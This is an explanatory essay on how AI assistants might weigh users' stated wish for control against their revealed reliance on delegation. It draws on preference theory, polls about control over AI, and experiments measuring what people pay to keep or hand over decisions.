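# Stated autonomy, revealed convenience, and which an AI assistant should honour

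## What do stated, revealed and reflective preferences mean?

An AI assistant is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks for a person. Its developers have to decide how often it should stop to ask the user instead of acting on its own. They have two kinds of evidence about what users want. When asked, people commonly say they want to stay in control of their decisions. But people also leave default settings unchanged, approve prompts out of habit and hand over whole tasks. Most of the vocabulary for this gap predates AI assistants and comes from economics and philosophy.

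Marta, an imaginary user, has a job and attends an evening course. When she sets up her assistant, she writes in its instructions that she wants to stay in charge, so it asks for her approval before it sends anything. Over the next month it drafts replies to her work email, and she approves every one, usually within seconds. When a course assignment falls due, she has the assistant write it and hands it in. After a quarrel with her partner, she asks for a message that might mend things and sends it unchanged. In all three cases, what she did seems to differ from what she asked for.

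### Three kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want in a survey, an interview or an instruction, such as Marta's instruction about staying in charge. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, given the options and costs they faced. Marta's could be inferred from her month of approvals. A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. Nobody has observed Marta's reflective preference, and her instruction is at best evidence of it, since she may have typed it in a hurry and before she knew what the assistant was like.

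Stated, revealed and reflective preferences are all comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard analysis, in which to have a preference is to rate one thing above another. "I want to stay in charge" gives only one side of the comparison. Marta might mean that she wants a veto over what goes out in her name, or that she wants to choose the words herself even if it takes her an hour a day.

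How far statements and choices diverge can depend on this kind of vagueness. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that did better on the researchers' automatic text measure of it. Concrete requests were a better guide to ratings, as participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight when scoring. The same people can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on how a researcher turns their words into a measure. Similarly, Marta's approvals are consistent with being "in charge" if that means having a veto.

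A person may also know what she wants and be wrong about why. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of invented emails and choose which one they would rather have AI help draft. Their choices correlated with the effort of composing the reply (0.60 across 16 scenarios) but not with urgency. Yet when the participants ranked the reasons for their choices, urgency ranked highest on average. The researchers call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because urgency ranked only slightly above effort (mean ranks of 2.06 and 2.18) and the behaviour they measured was answers about hypothetical emails. The result still suggests some caution about the reasons people give for wanting help.

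Instructions are also hard to write. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent received only the choices and another only the prompt. On 13 new pairs, the first agent matched the person's own picks 74% of the time and the second 71%. The gap closed when an AI wrote the prompts, so adequate prompts were possible but the participants had not written them. The three-point difference is small, and choosing between lotteries is very different from handling a quarrel with a partner. But when participants could choose between the two agents, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance would predict.

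### Samuelson's idea

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed letting choices stand in for preferences altogether. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure that buyers expected from them, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Samuelson suggested starting again from choice alone and "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, stresses that several distinct theories grew out of this suggestion. The basic inference is that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought.

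This works only if her choices are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if she chooses A when B is available, she never chooses B when A is available.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she spends $10 on basket A, which holds 2 apples and 4 pears. Basket B, with 6 apples and 2 pears, would also have cost $10, so she has revealed a preference for A over B. The next week the prices swap, and she spends $14 on basket B, although A would have cost only $8. She has broken the condition, and no fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both choices. If she had spent the $14 on 3 apples and 8 pears instead, there would have been no conflict, because that basket would have cost $19 in the first week, more than the $10 she spent.

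Later economists extended the test to longer chains, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. The strongest result is a theorem that Afriat proved in 1967. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) restates it: a finite record of prices and purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of the chain test exactly when some utility function fits the whole record. A utility function here only scores baskets of goods, giving higher scores to the ones the shopper prefers.

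The theorem does not connect those scores to what is good for her. Inferring her welfare from her choices takes two further steps, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare. Economists and philosophers often take the first for granted, according to *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), and the second relies on a philosophical theory that has rivals. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares every year never violates the weak axiom. But *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) points out that workers in surveys rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Her consistent choice may therefore reflect a mistake about risk rather than a taste for it.

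A person's decisions can also reveal opposite preferences at different times. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, for a person who counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Well in advance, she halves both the effort and the benefit, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her and she plans to do it. When it is time to start, the effort counts in full, the sum becomes −4 + 3 = −1, and she drops the plan. Marta may have decided on Sunday to write her own assignment and then given it to the assistant on Thursday night for the same reason.

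People can also break Samuelson's condition for good reasons. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells an example that the economist Amartya Sen made famous. A guest declines the last apple on the table to avoid looking greedy, but would have taken one if there had been several. If we consider only the fruit, the guest's preference between an apple and no apple reverses, but good manners explain the reversal. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. If Marta sends a draft to a supplier unchanged but rewrites one to her manager, she looks inconsistent only if we describe both decisions just as "accept or rewrite".

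Sen had made a broader complaint in 1977, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. Economists gave each person a single ranking and expected it to describe her choices, reflect her interests, represent her welfare and summarise her view of what should be done. One reply is to treat a preference as only a summary of a pattern of choices, as some economists do. On this view, what Marta prefers about her inbox is simply what she does there. Opponents, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so her approvals are evidence that still needs interpreting. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that the word "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare. If that is right, part of the disagreement over what Marta "really" prefers is about what the word means.

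Reflective preferences are meant to keep the link with welfare by improving the conditions of choice. The philosopher Richard Arneson defined a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. These are hard to work out from the preferences she has now. Reflection may form a preference where there was none before, as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues. A person's judgement may also depend on when she makes it. Marta, for example, could be glad of the finished assignment in June and regret it in the exam. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end of the period in question.

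### Three senses of autonomy

Marta's phrase "in charge" raises a similar problem, because autonomy has several meanings. Broadly, it means governing one's life by one's own values. The philosopher Joel Feinberg counted at least four uses of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Three senses matter for someone with an assistant.

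A person can hold the right to decide, meaning that nothing happens in her name if she objects. She can exercise that right by considering a draft and deciding what to do with it. She can also live by her own values, so that what she does, or has others do for her, reflects what she cares about and would acknowledge as her own.

Any of these can be present without the others. With her inbox, Marta has the right but hardly exercises it if she barely glances at the drafts. Her values may be in no danger, because few people care deeply how they confirm a meeting. With the assignment, she did exercise the right, in a single decision to hand over all the work. That decision probably did not serve her values if she enrolled to learn to write, but it may have served them quite well if the course is a formality her employer insists on. The message to her partner is a harder case. She approved it,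 and every sentence may be true, but her partner will read it as her own attempt to find the words, and she may care about having made that attempt. Someone else might rewrite every line the assistant produces while following wishes that a manipulative friend has planted, and so exercise the right constantly without living by their own values.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can delegate and remain autonomous. Some judge by how she came to the arrangement, so she can delegate a great deal and still be fully autonomous if she thought about it freely and still endorses it. Others require "substantive independence" and deny that anyone who lives under another's direction is autonomous, however freely she agreed to it. The usual objection to this stricter view is that it builds one approved way of living into the definition of autonomy. Neither group would worry much about Marta's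 inbox, but both might worry about an assistant that ran most of her life.

### Convenience, and a right that she seldom uses

Convenience, which competes with autonomy here, means saving time, effort or attention, including the effort of deciding. People usually get it through delegation, letting another person or a system make a choice or carry out a task for them. As an example of the risks, Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

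People often get convenience without asking for it. A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing, and the opt-out rate is the share of people who leave it. Beshears and colleagues give figures for four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining the company, between 25% and 43% of new employees belonged to the plan if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically, an opt-out rate of about 4% to 14%. Friction cost, the time, effort and attention needed to change a setting or refuse an offer, may explain part of the difference. It is difficult to know how much to infer from a choice made under friction.

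With these terms it is possible to say what Marta's approvals do to her statement. Her statement was about an arrangement: she wants a veto, as against having none. Her clicks were choices within that arrangement, between sending a draft and changing it. At no point did she choose to give up the veto when she could have kept it, so even by Samuelson's own condition she has contradicted nothing. She left the approval step switched on all month, which if anything supports what she said. (It supports it only weakly if approval was the default and she never looked at the setting.)

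It is also reasonable to want a right that one rarely uses. Many people skip most local elections but would be outraged to lose the vote. Suppose each draft has an independent 1% chance of containing something Marta would want to stop, such as a discount she has no authority to offer. The chance that fifty drafts in a row contain nothing of the kind is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Marta would therefore most likely approve all fifty even if she read them carefully and valued her veto highly, because the veto is valuable for stopping the rare bad draft. She may also care about the process for its own sake. Osmani explains Sen's distinction between an outcome on its own and an outcome together with the way it came about, and a person can reasonably prefer "the email went out because I agreed" to "the same email went out".

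If Marta had stopped reading the drafts after the first week, the record would show the same fifty approvals. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence either way about whether someone wants it. It would start to count against Marta's stated preference if she had approved drafts containing things she objects to, or if someone had offered to remove the approval step and she had accepted to save a few seconds a day.

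## What do people say about keeping control over AI?

Marta's wish to stay in charge is common, at least among people who answer surveys. In most polls on the subject, a clear majority say they want more control over AI or would not trust it to act unsupervised. But "control" means different things in these polls. A person may want to control what AI does in her own life, to reach a human when an institution uses AI on her, or to live in a society that keeps AI in check. She could want strict national rules for AI and still let an assistant manage her email.

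### AI in one's own life

The broadest evidence comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults conducted in June 2025. In the survey, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure. A year earlier, 55% wanted more control. AI experts largely want more too, according to Pew's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably does not explain the wish.

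The phrase "in your life" covers both a bank that uses AI to screen customers' loan applications and a customer who asks an assistant to plan her week. In the full list of questions and answers from Pew Research Center (2025), 57% say they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if they learned that an AI program would decide the outcome. People who ask for more control may well be thinking of cases like the bank's. If Marta told Pew that she wanted more control, we would still not know whether she wanted her approval step.

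Many people who want more control over AI are also willing to let it help them. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks, though only 13% said "a lot" and 60% said "a little". Since 61% wanted more control, and 73% and 61% add up to 134%, at least 34% of adults must have both wanted more control and been willing to accept help. As the demand for control grew, the share who thought they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them fell from 63% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and the share who were unsure rose by about as much.

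A YouGov poll in December 2025 asked more directly about letting AI act, and found that 72% of UK adults would not trust it to act on their behalf without approval. That figure includes both people who, like Marta, would be happy to approve the AI's actions and people who do not want it to act at all. The figure alone does not show how many are in each group.

### AI in other people's hands

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Asked how much "say" they had over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, 53% answered "not too much" or "none". Asked whether they wanted more, 63% said yes and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. In the same survey, 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI is making a diagnosis, and 56% thought so even for scheduling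 an appointment. These questions don't measure how much control people want over their own tasks, because patients don't choose their doctor's software. Wanting a say is also a weaker demand than wanting control, since a patient can have a say without a veto.

Only 16% of adults knew of a provider who had used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. At least 47% wanted more say without knowing of any use of AI in their own treatment, which suggests that many were expressing a principle or a general unease. Some of the unease may be about who chooses the AI, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots and that half of those users have asked one what is causing their symptoms. Pew did not publish how many of those who had asked also wanted more say over their doctor's AI.

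Support for a right to deal with a human is stronger still. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, in which more than 73% wanted the law to guarantee this right in healthcare, the courts, education and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and extended to the people who view AI most positively. Like Marta's veto, the right matters most on the rare occasion when something goes wrong, such as a rejected benefit claim.

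Questions about society produce the largest majorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. But this is a view about government, and a voter can want humanity to stay in control of AI without wanting to approve her assistant's emails.

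### Which tasks people would hand over

Researchers have to ask about particular tasks to find out which ones people would hand over to AI and which they would keep. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They recruited them between April and July 2026 through their own networks and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, ranging from recipe search to support in emotional distress. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. For the main question, participants supposed that an AI could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4).

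Few answers were at the extremes, with 16% "none" and 15% "the entire amount". The averages differed by area, and so did the prices participants said they would pay for an automated version of the task.

| Area of life | How much AI should do (mean, 0–4) | One-time price offered (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
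| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5 |

In mental health, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% in travel. In communication, a quarter of answers were "the entire amount", the highest share of any area. Communication would include Marta's work emails and perhaps also the message to her partner, and an average for the whole area can't distinguish between them. Each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to compare individual tasks reliably.

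Wheeler and colleagues then tested which factors predicted the answers, using a statistical model that included all the factors together and allowed for each person having answered nine times. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, participants wanted about 0.47 points more automation, which amounts to a difference of about 1.9 points between no trust and complete trust on the 0-to-4 automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Worry about privacy made no detectable difference once the other factors were accounted for.

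These are associations between answers that people gave in one sitting, and some are less informative than they look. Wanting an AI to lead is close to wanting automation, and people may have used AI for a task because they were already willing to delegate it. The result about fulfilment is small but useful. It suggests that someone may keep a task because she enjoys it, regardless of who has the right to decide, and polls about control tend to miss that motive.

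Wheeler and colleagues' best-known phrase is likely to be "bounded autonomy", their name for an arrangement in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps oversight or the final decision. The autonomy is the AI's. They based the term on written answers about how participants wanted the AI to do the task. One participant wanted an AI to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 66% were requests for help or collaboration, 48% were requests for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% were both.

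However, only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. That is weak support for saying that participants "often" favoured bounded autonomy, unless any request for help counts as a wish for control. It should not, because a person who wants an AI to suggest recipes has not said who should decide what to cook. But 8.8% probably understates the demand for control. The question did not mention approval, so people had to bring it up unprompted, and it went only to participants who had accepted at least a little automation, which excluded the people most opposed to it. A direct question about approval for each scenario would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

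The participants were also unusually favourable to AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it and 54% used language models at least daily, whereas in Pew's national sample only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Even so, the participants wanted to hand over little control in mental health. Their averages for travel and email are probably higher than the general public's would be.

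A larger study of paid work, the 2025 audit *Future of Work with AI Agents* by Shao and colleagues, covered 844 tasks in 104 US professions. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, it compared how much human involvement workers wanted with how much experts considered technically necessary. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human agency than the experts thought necessary. The scenario study is consistent with this, since work ranked in the lower half of its nine areas.

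The experts judged what a task needs and the workers said what they wanted, so the gap between them doesn't show that the workers got the facts wrong. A worker can accept that an AI could write the report alone and still want to write half of it. She may take pride in the work, expect to answer for its errors, or fear for her job. Pride in the work is a reason for an assistant to let her do it, but if she fears being blamed for errors, she may need only a chance to check the result. The experts' judgments also go out of date quickly, because tasks technically require less human help as AI systems improve.

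### What the answers leave out

Pew Research Center warns in its account of its methods that question wording can bias a poll. Three more specific problems affect the surveys on control, some surveys more than others.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. The scenario study is the most exposed to it, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge, because participants never dealt with an agent that made a serious mistake or saved them an afternoon. One participant valued a one-time service at $200,000 but did not have to pay for it. The bias could go either way. Participants had to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, so they might delegate less to a real one. But those who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation, so experience may also make people more willing to delegate. YouGov's question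 about letting AI act has a similar weakness, especially since 37% of the adults in its poll said they never use AI. Pew's question about the control people have now and AP-NORC's about government priorities are less exposed because they do not ask people to predict their own behaviour.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. It probably inflates the stated demand for control, because wanting to make one's own decisions sounds responsible and admitting that one would rather not bother sounds lazy. People usually feel this pressure more when they are talking to an interviewer. Pew's 2025 figures should be fairly safe from it, since 4,842 of the 5,023 participants answered online and only 181 by telephone. AP-NORC also combined online and telephone interviews. In the scenario study, the bias may have reduced the stated demand for control, because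 some participants were recruited through AI researchers' networks, and these participants may have wanted to seem comfortable with AI.

The most serious problem with nearly all of the polls is probably that they don't mention what people would have to give up for more control. Pew let people say they were comfortable with their control or wanted more of it, but gave no option for wanting less and didn't mention the time or effort that more would take. It is hardly surprising that most people want more of something good when they don't have to give anything up for it. Guaranteeing a human in every benefits office would likewise cost money or lengthen queues. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each government priority separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing between them. About eight in ten said human control was important, about the same share said so of protecting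 workers, and majorities said so of the environment and the economy.

Questions that mention a benefit but no risk have the opposite fault. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed people in several countries and found that, among those who had not yet used autonomous AI, 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at the checkout, and 34% would prefer it to resolve customer service problems without involving them. Both groups are minorities, but the second wants the kind of unsupervised action that 72% of Britons told YouGov they would not trust. The samples differ, so we cannot attribute the contrast to wording alone, but a pollster could plausibly get either result by choosing whether to mention the benefit or the risk.

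Wheeler and colleagues did ask what people would pay for automation. Participants wanted the most automation in travel but offered a median of only $5 for it, while at work they wanted less and offered $15. The study did not ask what anyone would give up to keep the final decision. For Marta, that is mostly time. If she checks thirty drafts a day and each takes twenty seconds, she spends ten minutes a day on approvals. A better survey question would ask whether she still wants to approve drafts knowing how long it takes. Observing whether she keeps doing it would be better evidence still, which is why some researchers link surveys to usage records and others run experiments in which keeping a decision costs real money.

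## Will people pay to make their own decisions?

The polls offered people more control without mentioning a cost. In economists' experiments where keeping a decision costs money, participants on average pay to keep it, although a sizeable minority pay to avoid deciding. Because paying is a behaviour, these results count against the view that people value autonomy only in what they say.

### Separating control from its results

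Most reasons for making a decision yourself concern the result. Marta may check her drafts because she knows the supplier better than the assistant does and expects to catch mistakes. Economists call the benefit of a better result the instrumental value of deciding. The intrinsic value is whatever deciding is worth to her apart from any better result. To measure it, an experimenter has to remove or subtract the instrumental value.

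Suppose a participant wins $20 if someone answers a quiz question correctly. She has a 45% chance of getting it right herself, worth $9 in expectation, and a delegate has a 50% chance, worth $10. If she knows both figures and still answers it herself, she gives up an expected $1, a control premium of 10% of the delegate's expected value. Her attitude to risk cannot explain this, since the prize is the same either way and the delegate is more likely to win it. But if she overconfidently puts her own chance at 60%, she expects $12 from answering herself, so her choice no longer shows that she would pay for control. A single choice also shows only the minimum she would give up. She might have turned down a delegate worth $12 too, and the experimenter would have to keep improving the offer until she accepts to find her limit.

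### Relying on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, ran an experiment much like this one with 108 participants at the University of Delaware. In the main version, 86 of them previewed ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from a partner's, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose, ten times, whether a $20 prize would depend on one of their own answers or one of their partner's. Their estimates stayed on the screen while they chose.

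People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have relied on themselves in half of the choices. The participants were overconfident, so their own estimates would have justified doing so in 56.3% of choices. They actually did so in 59.9%, so the wish for control accounts for about a third of the excess over 50%. They were more willing to keep control when it cost them little. When their estimates for the two options were within ten percentage points of each other, they relied on themselves in 65.8% of choices, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates justified. They rarely kept control when their estimates favoured the other option by much more than ten points.

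Owens and colleagues estimate the average premium at $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of average earnings from these choices, depending on how they treat people who never knowingly gave up money. On the stricter reading, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 had a positive one and six had a negative one. Many of the 45 still showed a mild preference for control, since most of those who faced a tie always broke it in their own favour.

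Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied the right to put effort into selecting a project whose outcome also affected other people, which is closer to a manager's authority than betting on one's own quiz answer is. They had participants evaluate the monetary consequences separately, and took whatever participants had given up beyond those consequences as the value of the right itself. This premium was larger than in later work that isolates choice more narrowly, perhaps because the right also gives its holder power over someone else.

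People may want to make their own decisions because they like relying on themselves, rather than because they want power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. If the same holds when people use AI assistants, a person may keep writing her own reports because she likes doing things herself, and a veto over the assistant's version would not satisfy her.

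In the next experiment, self-reliance could not improve the result. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked 50 people in London to pick repeatedly between two coloured shapes, either to win £10 or to avoid losing £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice rounds, participants played another 120 in which they could hand the choice to an "advisor", an algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. In a round to win £10, for example, an advisor with 90% accuracy and a £5 fee was a bad deal, worth about £4 against £5 for guessing.

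Delegating to the advisor was the better deal in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29% of them. They kept the choice in almost half of the rounds where delegating was better, and delegated in only 5% of the others. This cost them an average of about £0.70 in expected value per round, and the amount was almost the same for gains and losses. The researchers asked participants how accurate they thought they were, and concluded that overconfidence could not explain the result. However, they asked only once, at the end, so some overconfidence may remain in the estimate.

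### Paying to choose between equals

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp avoid the problem of beliefs by finding two options that a participant likes equally, then asking what she would pay to choose between them herself. Because she likes both equally, the outcome is as good for her if a delegate chooses as if she does.

The options are lotteries. Lottery A pays 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance, an average of 1,350 points. Lottery B pays either 600 points or a larger sum X, with equal chances. A participant chooses between A and B ten times while a computer adjusts X to find the value at which she switches to B. Someone who ignores risk switches when X is 2,100, because B then also averages 1,350 points, but a cautious person needs a higher X.

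Suppose she switches at 2,300. The program offers her lottery A and the version of B with X at 2,300. In ten further rounds, she can choose between them herself at a stated price or let an anonymous participant choose for free. That participant receives a fixed payment and so has no stake in the outcome. The price changes each round and can be negative, meaning she receives a bonus for choosing. If she cared only about points, she would delegate whenever the price was positive and choose for herself whenever there was a bonus. If she is willing to pay up to 67 points to choose, her control premium is 67/1,350, or about 5%.

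That was the average among the 1,422 people in the main study, whom the researchers recruited online in 2021 and 2022. But few of them were average in this sense:

| What participants did | Share | Average amount, as a share of the lottery's value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Neither | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to delegate | 27.1% | 9% |

The method works only if participants liked the two lotteries equally, so the program also estimated how consistent each person's choices were. Among the most consistent half, the average premium was slightly higher, at 5.6%. The 743 participants who chose between the two lotteries split almost evenly, with 49.3% taking A. Freundt and colleagues calculate that the most consistent participants could have gained less than 1% by choosing well, so errors in matching the lotteries cannot explain the premium they paid.

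Participants in the 2021 wave also answered five standard sets of questions about autonomy and control, and none of the sets predicted how much people would pay. Most of them measure how much control people feel they have, not how much they want. But one measures the desire for control, and people who scored higher on it were not detectably more willing to pay. A survey may therefore be a poor way to identify people who would give something up for control. A choice between two lotteries may also be too narrow to capture what those people had in mind when they answered.

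### People who would rather not choose

Choice aversion, the wish to avoid making a decision, is less familiar than the wish for control, but it is not a mistake or an oddity. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* treats delegation as something that can have both a drawback, the loss of control, and a benefit, freedom from responsibility for the outcome. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points out that people routinely give up some freedom of choice to employers, families and governments in return for economic security.

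Neither explanation quite fits the 27% who paid to delegate. Paying gave them no security, and they had little to be responsible for when the two lotteries were equally good. Some may have wanted to avoid regretting their choice if it paid badly. Others may like leaving things to chance. Freundt and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by other economists, 29% of participants paid to have a random device choose between lotteries.

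They also ran a version of their experiment, with 195 participants, in which the delegate was a coin toss. The share who paid to delegate was 31%, about the same as before, which suggests that these people wanted to avoid choosing and did not much mind who or what chose for them. The average premium for choosing fell from 67 points to 33, so people in the main study were probably paying partly to stop another person from deciding for them. This is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that independence from others was not a significant motive, although the tasks were different and a coin toss, unlike a person, has known odds.

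### Delegating to AI

The coin experiment cannot show how people would treat an AI system, which is not a person but, unlike the coin, makes judgments. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

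*Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) found the same order in a game where the cost of keeping control is easy to calculate. Participants looked for the best of 35 cards, all but one face down. A participant who searched for herself chose her chance of success, E, and paid 25E² tokens for it. If she succeeded, she could take a card worth 40 tokens, and if she failed, she was left with one worth 10. Her best choice was a 60% chance of success, which cost 9 tokens and left her with an average of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 − 9 = 19 tokens.

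She could instead use a free assistant, which looked only for a card worth 24 tokens. The better of the two assistants found it 80% of the time and otherwise took the card worth 10, so it was worth 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 10 = 21.2 tokens on average. Searching for herself therefore cost her at least 2.2 tokens, or about 10% of that amount. Participants tended to keep control even when delegating would have paid more, but they delegated more to virtual assistants than to human ones with the same success rate. The 10% measures a taste for control less reliably than the figure from the lotteries does, because few people would work out these sums in their heads, and some may have thought that their own search would pay more.

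These findings change how we should interpret research on "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. If a study offers people only their own judgment or an algorithm's, researchers cannot tell whether people who reject the algorithm dislike algorithms or dislike delegating. Offering a human delegate as well helps researchers distinguish the two. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that participants were less willing to delegate to a human than to an AI, and suggest that the aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself.

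People seem less reluctant to use an algorithm when they keep a little control over it, as we would expect if they object to losing control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier work in which people refused algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could adjust the prediction slightly. If they had doubted the algorithm's competence, such a small adjustment should not have reassured them much.

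Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, varied control and benefits separately in three experiments with 841 participants. In one of them, 211 people imagined investing part of their income with the help of a human expert or an algorithm. Each helper either gave advice or moved the money without asking, and promised a return of either 3% or 21%. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments, both control and benefits influenced the choice, and their relative weight differed between investing and dating. Nobody's money was at risk, so these are only stated preferences, but participants had to consider both sides of the trade-off.

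In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, a study of negotiation with several parties, 44% of participants preferred an AI advisor and only 19% preferred an AI delegate, although the delegate produced the largest gains. Those who chose the advisor often said that it kept them in control. The researchers call this a control premium, but they acknowledge that showing people how well the AI performed could have settled doubts about its ability. Someone who does not know that the delegate earns more has not knowingly given up gains for control, so the preference may not be a control premium in the strict sense. It resembles the "bounded autonomy" that Wheeler and colleagues found in their survey. They recommend letting users set separately how much of the work an AI does and who has the final say.

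Algorithm aversion therefore probably comes partly, but not entirely, from a wish to decide. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, which a general preference for autonomy would not explain. An assistant that gives its user a veto would satisfy her wish to decide but might still lose her trust after one bad email.

### Small prizes and easy choices

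The sums in these experiments are small. For the online participants in Freundt and colleagues' study, 67 points were worth less than seven pence. The researchers repeated the experiment with 123 Swiss students at a much higher exchange rate, and the average premium was 43 points, or about 0.22 Swiss francs. In points, this was not significantly different from the online result, so people did not stop paying when the money mattered a little more. We cannot infer from this what anyone would pay to control a pension or a medical treatment. People might insist on deciding because so much is at stake, or they might be relieved to leave the decision to someone better qualified.

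The experiments also cover only cases where someone offers to make a decision for another person. Freundt and colleagues point out that the person might have been better off if nobody had made the offer and the delegate had just chosen. This is awkward for designers of assistants, because asking "Shall I handle this?" could itself make a user want to keep a task she would never have missed.

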